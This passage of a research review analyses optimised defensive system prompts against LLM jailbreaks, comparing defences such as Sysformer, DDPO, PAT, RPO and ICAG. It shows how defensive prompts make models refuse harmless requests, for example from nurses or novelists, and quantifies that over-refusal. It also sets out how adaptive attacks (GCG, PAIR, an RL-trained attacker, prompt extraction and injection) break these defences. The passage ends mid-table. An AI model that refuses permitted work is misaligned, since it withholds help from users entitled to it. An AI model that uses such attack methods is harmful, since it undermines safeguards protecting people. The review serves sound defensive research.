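$$\hat S^{(l)}=\text{CrossAttention}\big(\text{SelfAttention}(\hat S^{(l-1)}),\,P\big)$$

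and the model receives $\hat S^{(2)}$.

The training loss has up to four parts. The first rewards a standard refusal of harmful requests, and the second rewards normal answers to harmless ones. The third rewards internal representations that make the two kinds of request easy to tell apart. The fourth keeps the new system prompt close to the original to preserve the deployer's other instructions.

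Sharma and colleagues measured refusals, not attack success. The table shows the percentage of JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests that each model refused, with no jailbreak applied:

| Model | Fixed text prompt | Fixed soft prompt | Sysformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 33 / 7 | 40 / 7 | 93 / 17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 / 3 | 17 / 3 | 90 / 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 83 / 13 | 87 / 13 | 100 / 10 |
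| Llama-2-7B | 100 / 70 | 100 / 57 | 90 / 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 30 | 100 / 30 | 97 / 3 |

The two Llama models already refused every harmful request, and Sysformer mainly stopped them from refusing harmless ones. With Sysformer, Zephyr and Phi refused harmful requests more often, but they also refused more of the harmless ones.

The fixed soft prompt used the same losses as Sysformer, but Sysformer also takes the request as input and has far more parameters. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. The test was also small, with 30 requests of each kind, so a single answer changes a rate by 3.3 points. Results on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, are more reassuring. Networks trained on JailbreakBench made the five models refuse 93 to 100 percent of them.

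However, when Sharma and colleagues applied 16 jailbreak attacks to the harmful requests, Sysformer did about as well as the fixed prompts. It improved only after they added examples of six of the attacks to its training data.

In their wider test of 28 attacks, the retrained version's average refusal rate was 48 percent on Zephyr, 53 on Phi, 67 on Llama-2 and 73 on Mistral. These results don't support their description of it as refusing almost all jailbreaks on every model except Phi. The rates were at most 2 points lower than on the attacks used in training, so the protection carried over to new attacks, but it was patchy against both. The attack success rate may be lower than the share of requests that weren't refused, because a model that doesn't refuse a garbled request can still give a useless answer.

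Sysformer also gives users some influence over the system prompt that is supposed to constrain them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the risk but expect it to be hard to exploit, because the network works on embeddings and doesn't reason about meaning. That offers little protection against an attacker who has the weights, because gradients pass through both the extra network and the model, so GCG could tune a message against both at once.

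### An extra vector inside the model

Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), a method from Obidov and colleagues, uses the target model itself to interpret each message the defence must respond to. They considered having a separate language model write a defence for each message, but rejected the idea because a small model would misinterpret complicated messages and a large one would be slow.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. DDPO uses these as follows:

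1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, and find the layer at which their hidden states are least alike. In the five models tested, it was 62 to 81 percent of the way through the stack.
2. Run a new message up to that layer and take the hidden state of its last token.
3. Feed this into a small two-layer network, which outputs one new vector.
4. Insert the vector after the message, as if it were the hidden state of one more token, and pass everything to the next layer.
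5. Keep the same vector for the rest of the answer.

Training updates only the small network. The loss rewards refusing harmful prompts and giving useful answers to harmless ones. The training data included just 50 jailbreaks, generated by GCG or written by people.

The test covered nine kinds of harmful prompt, seven of them absent from training. One of the nine was the plain request with no jailbreak. "Fixed vector" is a version of DDPO that inserts the same trained vector for every message. These are the average attack success rates, in percent:

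| Model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO | Fixed vector | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 40.1 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4 | 21.3 | 3.0 | 16.2 | 47.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| OpenChat-7B | 71.2 | 69.3 | 71.4 | 62.9 | 79.3 | 1.0 |

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. On DeepSeek and OpenChat, the least resistant on their own, PAT and RPO barely reduced the number of successful attacks, and DRO reduced it modestly. DDPO stopped nearly every attack on both models.

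The fixed vector is meant to show that DDPO works because it adapts. But on three models it made attacks more successful than they were with no defence, although its training rewarded refusals. With the fixed vector, the same three models answered at least 96 percent of the harmless prompts, so training may have favoured helpfulness too strongly. A different balance between the two losses could have produced a better fixed vector, so the benefit of adapting is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

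DDPO works much like a classifier built into the model. The small network detects a harmful request from the hidden state and inserts a vector that triggers a refusal. To get past it, an attacker has to make a harmful request look harmless at one particular layer. Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the weights, but they report no attack tuned against DDPO, so the near-zero rates apply to attackers who haven't adapted to it.

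DRO, Sysformer and DDPO lie between changing the prompt and changing the weights. They leave the model's own weights unchanged, but they train new parameters using gradients from inside the model, and someone has to insert the resulting numbers while the model runs. For Llama-3-8B, DDPO's network has about 4 million parameters, and Sysformer's would have on the order of a hundred million. Like the artificial tokens of Chen and colleagues, these methods work on a closed model only if the provider builds them in.

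### Borrowing the defence of a similar model

A firm with dozens of models, or one model with dozens of system prompts, may not want to search for a new defence for each one. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tests whether a new model can use the defence from the model that behaves most like it.

To compare models, they send the same *m* test prompts to each and convert the answers into embeddings. If $\mu_{i,q}$ is the average embedding of model *i*'s answers to prompt *q*, the distance between models *i* and *j* is

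$$D_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m}\lVert\mu_{i,q}-\mu_{j,q}\rVert^2}$$

This requires only the models' answers. The in-context defence uses a single refused attack as its example. For each of 23 development models, Helm and colleagues tried 220 such examples on 99 attacks and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate. Every other model then received the example chosen for its nearest neighbour.

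Across 51 target models, borrowing from the nearest neighbour among the development models lowered the attack success rate by 3.8 percentage points more than borrowing from a random one, as measured by a judge that looks for refusal phrases. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference was 1.4 points. On the 30 targets that had a development model from the same provider, the nearest neighbour also lowered the rate more than a random model from that provider did, by 4.1 points with the first judge and 0.9 with the second.

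A second experiment varied only the system prompt and kept the model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, fixed. Before any defence, attack success rates ranged from 22.1 to 79.6 percent across the 100 system prompts. But choosing the nearest neighbour's example instead of a random one gained only 1.0 percentage point. Ten of the 21 development configurations shared the same example, so a random choice often gave the same defence.

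Choosing an example for each model also added little in the first experiment. On the 15 targets that received every development model's defence, the nearest neighbour's example lowered the attack success rate by 27.6 points under the phrase-matching judge. Giving all 15 the single best example lowered it by 28.2 points. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both reductions were 15.0 points. The best example is easy to identify only after the test, but Helm and colleagues conclude that the quality of the candidates limits the defence more than the choice of development model. On this evidence, a deployer should look for better examples before trying to match them to models.

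That conclusion may not hold for prompts made of detailed instructions. A refusal example has a similar effect on most models, but one model may follow a written rule that another misinterprets. For instance, the AEGIS prompt written for GPT-4.1-mini did badly on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite until Liu and colleagues reran the search on that model. A deployer can test a borrowed prompt with little effort and run a new search only if the prompt fails.

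## The cost to ordinary use

If a model obeys the system prompt "Refuse every request", its attack success rate is zero. The minimax objective counts only harmful answers, so no useful prompt can score better. A search over gibberish tokens can also produce a prompt that makes the model more likely to refuse every message. Researchers have tried to prevent this by penalising damage to harmless answers, including examples of wrong refusals in the search, and setting a minimum level of usefulness.

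### A price on damage

At each step of PAT, Mo and colleagues score the prefix on the attacked requests and on 25 harmless questions drawn from a set of 100. The search minimises *α* times the harmless loss plus (1 − *α*) times the refusal loss, so *α* sets the balance between the two. If *α* were 0.2, the search would accept a token that raised the harmless loss by 1 as long as it lowered the refusal loss by more than 0.25. A large gain in refusals can therefore outweigh much worse answers to harmless questions. The harmless questions are ordinary Bing searches, which rarely look like attacks, so including them does little to stop the model from refusing a novelist who asks it to write a con man's email.

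RPO has no such term. Zhou and colleagues tuned its suffix on harmful instructions alone, and report with some surprise that it didn't cause unnecessary refusals. They support this with general benchmark scores but don't report how many requests were refused.

### Wrong refusals as feedback

ICAG picks 50 of XSTest's 250 safe questions at random, and its defence agent adds rules to allow the ones that the model refuses. These questions resemble attacks much more than Bing searches do, so they test the prompt on safe requests that the model is likely to refuse. But the procedure sets no limit on over-refusal. GPT-3.5 decides how to reconcile the rules that allow safe questions with those against jailbreaks, and the resulting list can still be too strict.

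### A minimum level of usefulness

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, set a minimum instead. They defend against prompt extraction, in which a user gets the model to reveal its system prompt, including any trade secrets in it. A language model writes five short "shields" to add to the end of the system prompt. It then receives the best shields so far with their scores and writes five more, for up to ten rounds. If *L* measures how much of the system prompt leaks with shield *s* in place and *U* how useful the answers remain, the task is

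$$\min_{s}\ L(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(s)\ge 0.9$$

In practice, the search minimises $L(s)+100\max(0,\,0.9-U(s))$. The leakage score $L(s)$ differs by at most 1 between a shield that protects everything and one that protects nothing. Letting $U(s)$ fall 0.01 below the 0.9 minimum also adds 1, so no gain in secrecy can offset a larger shortfall.

The shields worked well against 59 extraction attacks that the search hadn't used. On system prompts written for applications such as customer support, the share of attempts that recovered the prompt's meaning fell from 42 to 8 percent on GPT-5-mini and from 59 to 5 percent on GPT-4.1-mini. A handwritten instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered these rates only to 28 and 51 percent. Jawad and Brunel didn't test jailbreaks. Few honest customers ask to see a system prompt, so extraction attempts are easier to separate from ordinary use than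 jailbreaks are.

Setting a minimum for usefulness also requires a good way to measure it. Jawad and Brunel measure how similar each answer is to a reference answer from GPT-4o, divide the similarity with the shield by the similarity without it, and average the ratios. Their scores of 99.7 to 114.8 percent seem to show no loss of usefulness, but an average of ratios can hide refusals. Suppose a shield raises one answer's similarity from 0.2 to 0.6 and turns another answer into a refusal, lowering its similarity from 0.8 to 0.2. The ratios are 3 and 0.25, so the average is about 1.6, even though one of the two users got no help.

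A deployer who doesn't want to fix a price or a minimum in advance can keep a Pareto front, which contains every prompt that no other prompt beats on both safety and usefulness. GEPA keeps a similar front across individual test examples. The three Defensive Prompt Patches that Xiong and colleagues made for Llama-2 show how a front narrows the choice. Their measure of usefulness is the win rate, the share of answers that an automatic judge prefers to those of an older OpenAI model:

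| Patch | Attack success rate (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 83.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 74.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 70.7 |

Patch 2 can be ruled out because patch 1 is better on both measures. To choose between the other two, the deployer has to decide whether lowering attack success by 1.3 points is worth losing 12.3 points of win rate. The prompt "Refuse every request" also stays on the Pareto front unless a useful prompt stops every attack, so the deployer still has to choose among the prompts on the front.

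### Scores on general benchmarks

The RPO and PAT papers both use MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. These are the scores without and with each defence:

| Defence | Model | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Vicuna-13B | 6.57 → 5.96 | 50 → 49 |
| RPO | Llama-2-7B | 6.18 → 6.05 | 46 → 46 |
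| RPO | GPT-3.5 | 8.32 → 7.81 | 68 → 66 |
| RPO | GPT-4 | 9.32 → 9.20 | 85 → 85 |
| PAT | Vicuna-7B | 6.55 → 6.68 | 51.2 → 50.9 |
| PAT | Llama-2-7B | 6.75 → 6.78 | 50.5 → 50.2 |
| PAT | GPT-3.5 | 8.39 → 8.06 | 64.6 → 60.8 |
| PAT | GPT-4 | 9.32 → 8.77 | 78.8 → 77.3 |

These results are hard to compare across the two papers. Llama-2-7B with no defence scored 6.18 on MT-Bench in one and 6.75 in the other, and that difference is larger than seven of the eight changes in the table.

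PAT did almost no harm to ordinary performance on the two open models, where Mo and colleagues tuned a separate prefix for each model. They attribute the small rise in MT-Bench scores to better coding and reasoning, which outweighed slightly worse answers in science and the humanities. Performance fell more on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prefix for those models came from Vicuna, so the search measured the damage only to Vicuna's answers. A deployer who borrows a prompt from another model should therefore measure its effect on ordinary performance again.

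Even so, PAT harmed ordinary use much less than the handwritten prompts in the same paper did. One of them, Self-Reminder, lowered GPT-4's MT-Bench score from 9.32 to 6.28, a surprisingly large drop for a few sentences about safety.

Xiong and colleagues found the following win rates, in percent:

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 90.3 |
| Self-Reminder | 64.8 | 88.8 |
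| Goal prioritisation | 34.3 | 56.6 |
| RPO | 79.2 | not tested |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | 83.0 | 75.1 |

The patch lowered Mistral's win rate by 15 points, much more than Self-Reminder did but less than goal prioritisation. The Llama-2 patch raised the win rate by 1.6 points, but it may have done so by making the answers longer. It includes a request for "a thorough response", and the win rate is biased towards long answers. Limiting undefended Llama-2 to a length of 300 instead of 1,000 lowered its win rate from 81.4 to 70.8 percent.

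*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* also reports better answers to harmless questions than those from undefended models or other defences. Kaneko and colleagues argue that jailbreaks tend to be long and convoluted, while good prompts are short and clear, so a rewriter that makes messages clearer could help with both defence and ordinary use. They measure usefulness by perplexity, which here reflects the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. This can show whether rewriting has garbled a question, but it doesn't measure how often the model refuses to answer harmless questions.

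### What the benchmarks miss

A defensive prompt is most likely to turn away people like a nurse who asks what dose of a common painkiller is fatal, a company's security trainer who wants a sample phishing email to show new staff, or a novelist who needs a con man's message to sound convincing. MT-Bench and MMLU contain few requests like these. MMLU does cover medicine, but its multiple-choice exam questions are very different from a request for a fatal dose.

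ICAG's results show how much this matters. Zhou and colleagues tested its prompts on MMLU and on the 200 XSTest questions that they hadn't used as feedback, with GPT-4o judging whether the model had wrongly refused. The over-refusal rates are in percent of those questions:

| Model | No defence | In-context defence | ICAG, round 0 | ICAG, round 10 | MMLU, no defence → round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
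| GPT-3.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 55.0 | 70.0 → 70.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.5 | 36.5 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 59.0 → 58.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 37.0 | 44.0 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 29.2 → 29.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.5 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 62.2 → 62.4 |

On GPT-3.5, ICAG raised over-refusal by 22.5 points while the MMLU score went up slightly. The MMLU score alone would support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt has no effect on general helpfulness, but the rise in over-refusal contradicts it. On Vicuna, MMLU couldn't have shown much damage, because random guessing scores 25 percent.

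Over-refusal fell between round 0 and round 10 on all four models, by 5.4 points on average. The later rounds added little robustness on most models, so reducing over-refusal may be their main benefit. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the feedback on wrong refusals, but they didn't test a version without it.

The refusal rates look too high. Röttger and colleagues found that an earlier Mistral-7B with no safety prompt refused outright only 0.8 percent of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 36.5 percent here. GPT-4o probably counted some cautious or partial answers as refusals. The increases are more informative than the rates, since the same judge rated every defence.

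An optimised defence can also reduce over-refusal, as Sysformer did on the two Llama models, although it increased over-refusal on Zephyr and Phi. The results show that a defence can greatly increase or reduce over-refusal. They do not show how large the effect would be on a current model, because the models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

### A million requests

Even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. A new prompt cuts the attack success rate by 20 percentage points and raises over-refusal by 1 point. It stops 200 harmful answers, but it also makes the model refuse 9,990 more of the 999,000 harmless requests, or about 50 for each harmful answer stopped.

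More generally, if *π* is the share of requests that are attacks, *a* the fall in the attack success rate and *o* the rise in over-refusal, the number of wrong refusals per harmful answer stopped is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,o}{\pi\,a}$$

If one request in a hundred were an attack, the same prompt would cause only about five wrong refusals for each harmful answer it stopped. Whether the prompt is a good choice for a service can therefore depend on what share of its requests are attacks.

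The increases on XSTest can't go straight into this formula, because most harmless requests don't sound dangerous. Suppose that 1 percent of them do, which makes 9,990, and that ICAG affects only these. Suppose also that the attacks resemble those in the ICAG paper. The prompts from round 10 would then have the following effects:

| Model | Harmful answers stopped | Extra wrong refusals | Refusals per answer stopped |
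|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 402 | 2,248 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 171 | 1,499 | 9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 138 | 1,648 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 1,948 | 130 |

Llama-3 already resisted nearly every attack, so the defensive prompt could prevent almost nothing, but it still caused nearly 2,000 wrong refusals. Deployers of well-trained models should be especially reluctant to add such a prompt just in case.

The deployer should also compare each prompt with the next best option, not just with no defence. On GPT-3.5, in-context defence would stop 200 harmful answers and cause 150 wrong refusals. Switching to ICAG would stop 202 more harmful answers but add about 2,100 wrong refusals, 14 times as many as in-context defence causes.

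Kaneko and colleagues' rewriter learns from every refusal as if it were correct, which is a further problem when most traffic is harmless. Their test mixed about 2,000 harmful requests with 4,000 harmless ones, so most refusals were probably correct. In the invented traffic, a model that refused 80 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless requests would produce 800 correct refusals and 9,990 wrong ones, so about 93 percent of the refusals the rewriter learned from would be mistakes.

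### How much harm the prompt prevents

Whether stopping one harmful answer justifies fifty wrong refusals depends on how harmful the answer is. If *H* is the harm that an average stopped answer would have done and *C* is the harm done by an average wrong refusal, the first prompt in the example is worth using only if *H* is more than about 50 times *C*. Stopping insulting limericks wouldn't justify the prompt, but stopping usable help with a weapon that could kill thousands easily would, even if the prompt stopped only one such answer in a million requests.

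Stopping an answer doesn't always prevent the harm. Suppose the prompt lowers the success rate from 40 to 20 percent per attempt. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times still has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once, down from 99 percent. The attacker may also find the same information elsewhere. Wrongly refused users can try again too, but a nurse who needs an answer quickly may not know how to reword the question, and some people will stop using the chatbot.

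A single penalty or minimum for all requests ignores these differences. PAT gives each of its 25 harmful requests the same weight, so preventing a rude joke counts as much as preventing instructions for a bomb. A deployer could instead weight each harmful request by the damage it could do, and each harmless one by how much the user needs the answer. Optimising with these weights would tend to allow many wrong refusals near the most dangerous subjects but very few elsewhere.

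An instruction never to write phishing messages, even for fiction, deliberately rules out requests from novelists and security trainers. This matters very little for a bank's customer-service chatbot, because few customers have a reason to ask for such messages, but it would stop a writing assistant or a security-training tool from doing work it is supposed to do. The harmless requests used in the search for a better prompt therefore have to come from the product's own users, and the deployer has to include the ones that sound most like attacks.

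## How optimised prompts fare against attackers who adapt to them

Most of the low attack success rates for optimised prompts come from attacks that were not tailored to the prompt. A scammer who is refused after claiming that his request is for a novel will change the story, and he can keep changing it until a version works.

A static test replays attacks prepared without regard to the defence, so it doesn't measure how well the defence resists attackers who adapt to it. JailbreakBench's comparison of defences, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), is a static test. A held-out test uses a type of attack that was not used to optimise the prompt. It measures whether the prompt protects against attacks outside its training pool, but it can also be static. In an adaptive test, the attacker searches for a new attack with the defence in place.

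The choice of test matters even for an undefended model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested prompt injection on GPT-5 Mini in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which a model reads messages and takes actions such as sending emails. The benchmark's fixed injection never succeeded, but an automated search that could try up to 800 injections per task succeeded on 75 percent of tasks.

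### What the attacker may know

Mo and colleagues designed PAT for attackers who can't see the defence or the model's weights. They argue that developers can keep both hidden, and that robustness against an attacker who knows everything is an ideal rather than a practical goal. Nasr and colleagues argue instead that testers should assume the attacker knows how the system works, because a design rarely stays secret. This assumption is standard in computer security and goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs.

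System prompts can leak, as Jawad and Brunel's extraction experiments show. An attacker can also adapt without seeing the prompt, since PAIR and TAP need only the model's answers.

To their credit, Mo and colleagues also tested attackers who know both the prefix and the weights. These are the attack success rates, in percent, with no defence, with a hidden prefix and with a known one:

| Attack | Vicuna-7B: none | Hidden | Known | Llama-2-7B: none | Hidden | Known |
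|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92 | 1 | 23 | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 5 | 37 | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| PAIR | 79 | 1 | 21 | 60 | 1 | 15 |
| TAP | 55 | 2 | 18 | 47 | 1 | 13 |

Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the prefix stopped about 97 percent when it was hidden from attackers and about two thirds when they knew it. Stopping two thirds is still a large reduction, but it leaves far more successful attacks than the "nearly 0" in the paper's abstract.

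PAIR normally revises its message after each answer, so it should adapt even to a prefix it can't see. Its jump from 1 to 21 percent on Vicuna suggests that, for the hidden test, Mo and colleagues prepared PAIR's messages without the prefix and then replayed them. If so, an attacker who can talk to the defended model but can't see the prefix could succeed much more than 1 percent of the time.

All four attacks were general-purpose programs from 2023. *TAO-Attack* (2026) tested PAT against a newer gradient-based attack, which succeeded 80 percent of the time, while I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, succeeded 60 percent of the time. Differences between the experiments may explain part of the increase, but PAT's protection seems to depend heavily on the attack used.

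### RPO at 1 percent and at 96 percent

Zhou and colleagues tested RPO against an attacker who can optimise an attack with the suffix in place. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose only from 16 to 20 percent, and GCG's from 0 to 1 percent. On Llama-2, both stayed at zero. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published success rates of 98 and 96 percent against the same defence. The two tests compare as follows:

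| | Zhou and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B | not named |
| Harmful requests | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
| Judge | Llama Guard | HarmBench's classifier, with manual checks |
| Attack through messages | PAIR, normally up to 90 messages per request | trained attacker, 32 sessions of 5 attempts |
| Result | 20% and 0% | 98% |
| Attack through gradients | GCG, 500 steps | GCG with its original settings, also 500 steps |
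| Result | 1% and 0% | 96% |

The trained attacker is a language model that had no safety training. It received the methods section of the RPO paper, proposed a message, saw the defended model's answer and a score, and tried again. Reinforcement learning then updated its weights, so it improved from session to session. PAIR's attacker can revise a message, but its weights never change. The trained attacker had 160 attempts and PAIR had 90, which is less than a twofold difference, so the learning probably matters more than the extra attempts.

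Search budget can't explain the gap for GCG, because both tests used the same nominal number of steps. Nor can the judge, because correcting for the jailbreaks that Llama Guard misses would raise GCG's 1 percent only to about 3, though it would raise PAIR's 20 percent to about 51. The change of benchmark isn't enough to explain the gap either, since Zhou and colleagues measured 65.6 percent for GCG on HarmBench against undefended Vicuna, well below 96.

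That leaves the target model and implementation details, such as the suffix's exact position in the conversation. Nasr and colleagues also give no success rate for their target without the suffix. Their result shows that an attacker can break a model defended by RPO almost every time, but not how much RPO slowed the attacker down.

*TAO-Attack* supports the higher figures. Its attack broke RPO on 92 percent of requests in 71 iterations, and another attack, I-GCG, broke it on 86 percent in 133. Zhou and colleagues had reported that a GCG string generally could not break the RPO suffix in 500 steps.

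In the original test, Zhou and colleagues also attacked RPO less severely than one of its rivals, a perplexity filter. Against the filter they used a version of GCG designed to get past such filters, which raised the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 1 to 14 percent. Against RPO they used ordinary GCG and PAIR with the suffix in place.

The zero success rates on Llama-2 are even less informative, because PAIR and GCG rarely broke that model even without a defence. Stronger attacks could break it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports a 90 percent success rate on undefended Llama-2 for an attack that combines a handwritten template with random search.

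Nasr and colleagues evaluated RPO together with two handwritten defences against prompt injection: Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the document. They report no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeed with and without these defences. They tested twelve defences in all, including trained ones, and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The figure for RPO was 98 percent, but they warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differ.

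### Why the prompts gave way

RPO's training pool contained only three kinds of jailbreak, and Zhou and colleagues recommend using more. The small pool could explain why the trained attacker succeeded, since its methods weren't in the pool, but not why GCG did, since GCG was included. A more likely reason for GCG's success is that RPO's suffix was probably never trained against a full-length search. Adding more kinds of attack wouldn't fix that unless each one also ran for longer.

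Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest another explanation, which is that RPO "only strengthens" the model's existing tendency to refuse. If a harmful request looks to the model like ordinary fiction, there is little tendency to strengthen. The same attacks should then work with and without the suffix, which fits what Nasr and colleagues saw. However, Nasr and colleagues report only a general impression across several defences, and they publish no count of attack types for RPO. To test the explanation, a researcher could measure how likely the undefended model is to refuse each attacked request, then check whether the suffix helps only where that probability is already substantial.

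A plain-language defence can also fail because the model doesn't follow its system prompt. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, found that models often overlook relevant guardrails or wrongly resolve conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did better, but unevenly. Further training on realistic examples helped considerably, as did classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the prompt's effect on the model's output. Neither remedy works by changing the prompt's wording, so a search over prompts can't provide them.

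The review *Prompt Governance?* (2026) cites studies in which models were only moderately accurate at resolving conflicting instructions, and sometimes followed the lower-priority instruction more reliably. Longer lists of guidelines can make behaviour less stable, which is a problem for methods such as ICAG that add a rule for every new jailbreak. The review also cites work in which explicit priorities made models more consistent, so the problem may shrink as training improves.

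It is less clear whether a long conversation weakens the system prompt. *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it must, because the prompt has a fixed length and its share of the text falls as the conversation grows. A 200-token prompt makes up 10 percent of a 2,000-token context but 0.2 percent of a 100,000-token one. However, the prompt can remain influential as its share shrinks, since a model can learn to attend closely to a few important tokens. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that none of the models it tested lost track of their instructions over hundreds of noisy turns. But that test mostly required models to recall stated facts, and irrelevant chatter is easier to withstand than a user trying to override the instructions.

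*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) uses a set-up that could help separate the effect of conflicting instructions from that of conversation length. The user contradicts the system prompt either in the first turn only or in every turn, and the instructions on each side are either weak or strong. A tester could add harmless text between the turns to see whether a longer conversation makes the model less likely to follow the system prompt.

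Long attack messages are unlikely to have caused RPO's failure. GCG adds only about 20 tokens to a request, and the successful message that Nasr and colleagues show from their trained attacker is one paragraph long.

### A 2 percent chance, a hundred times

A defence that fails on 2 percent of attempts sounds strong. But if every attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

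$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.02, the chance that at least one of *N* = 100 attempts succeeds is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent. An attacker with a program that rewords messages can make a hundred attempts in minutes.

The 2 percent in this formula has to be a rate per attempt. PAT's 2 percent against TAP on Vicuna is the share of requests for which an entire TAP run succeeded, so using it in the formula would count the attacker's repeated attempts twice.

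The attempts also have to differ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same message, sending that message a hundred times is equivalent to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that variety can come only from randomness in the attack or in the defended system, and recommends counting the distinct responses. In its main experiments, the median number of distinct responses was 97 to 100 percent of the number of attempts.

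Success rates also vary between requests. Suppose half of all harmful requests succeed 4 percent of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2 percent, but after 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one success is only 49 percent. If 2 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, that chance stays at 2 percent however often the attacker tries.

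*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. It also covers the case where every attempt uses a new, randomly chosen harmful request. The simple formula holds again in that case, because each attempt has the same average chance of success. So a reporter who only wants to show that a chatbot will say something harmful succeeds 87 percent of the time within 100 attempts, while a criminal who needs one particular answer may have much worse odds.

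Some attackers need more than one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the probability that at least one attempt succeeds with the probability that all of them do. A jailbreak that works half the time has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding in all ten. One success is enough for someone who wants a recipe, but someone selling an automated scam service needs a jailbreak that works nearly every time, so a system prompt that makes it unreliable may do real damage to the business.

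Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly reports a jailbreak in 1 percent of harmless answers will report at least one in 63 percent of hundred-attempt runs, even if the defence never fails. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests had a success rate of 100 percent when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, 50 percent when the language model Qwen3 was the judge, and about 42 percent in an informal manual review. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. The paper therefore recommends that researchers publish results for several numbers of attempts, with a record of each attempt.

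### Robustness as a price

Even the number of attempts is a crude measure of effort, because one step of GCG requires far more computing than one message from a template. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in arithmetic operations instead. Running *L* tokens through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* operations. Their version of GCG tests 128 candidate strings at each step and calculates a gradient that costs about as much as three more, so the search part of a step costs

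$$(128+3)\times 2NL$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters and a 100-token input, that is about 180 trillion operations. A template attack only requires generating and judging one answer.

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests an attack has broken against the operations it has used, and call the result a risk-compute curve. They summarise the curve by the compute needed to break half the requests, and by the average risk over the whole range of compute, divided by the operations used.

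The curves show differences that don't show up in the attack success rate. On HarmBench, a template attack with ten attempts broke 99 percent of requests on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 94 percent on the 7-billion-parameter version. But the compute this attack needed to break half the requests rose from 8.2 trillion operations on the smaller model to 22.8 trillion on the larger one. For GCG, which uses gradients, it rose from 20 trillion to about 400 trillion. An attacker who can use a template has no reason to use GCG on the larger model, because the template needs far less compute.

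Safety training can even make a model harder to break with one attack and easier to break with another. With PAIR, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took more compute to break than the original, 44.8 trillion operations against 31.3 trillion. With GCG, the attacker broke half the requests on the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations but never reached half on the original. A single robustness score would hide this difference, so each kind of attack needs its own curve.

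The absolute figures should be read with caution because, by the paper's own formula, one verdict from its 8-billion-parameter judge takes about 32 trillion operations, more than some of the totals. "Never" covers only ten steps, or 1,280 strings, whereas a standard GCG run tests 256,000. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested neither defensive prompts nor attacks adapted to a defence. Their method could still be used to test a defensive prompt, by running the strongest available attacks on the same model with and without it and plotting both curves.

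Nasr and colleagues' injection experiments come close to such a comparison for the two handwritten defences. The table gives the share of tasks on which their search succeeded within 800 queries, with the median number of queries to the first success in brackets:

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
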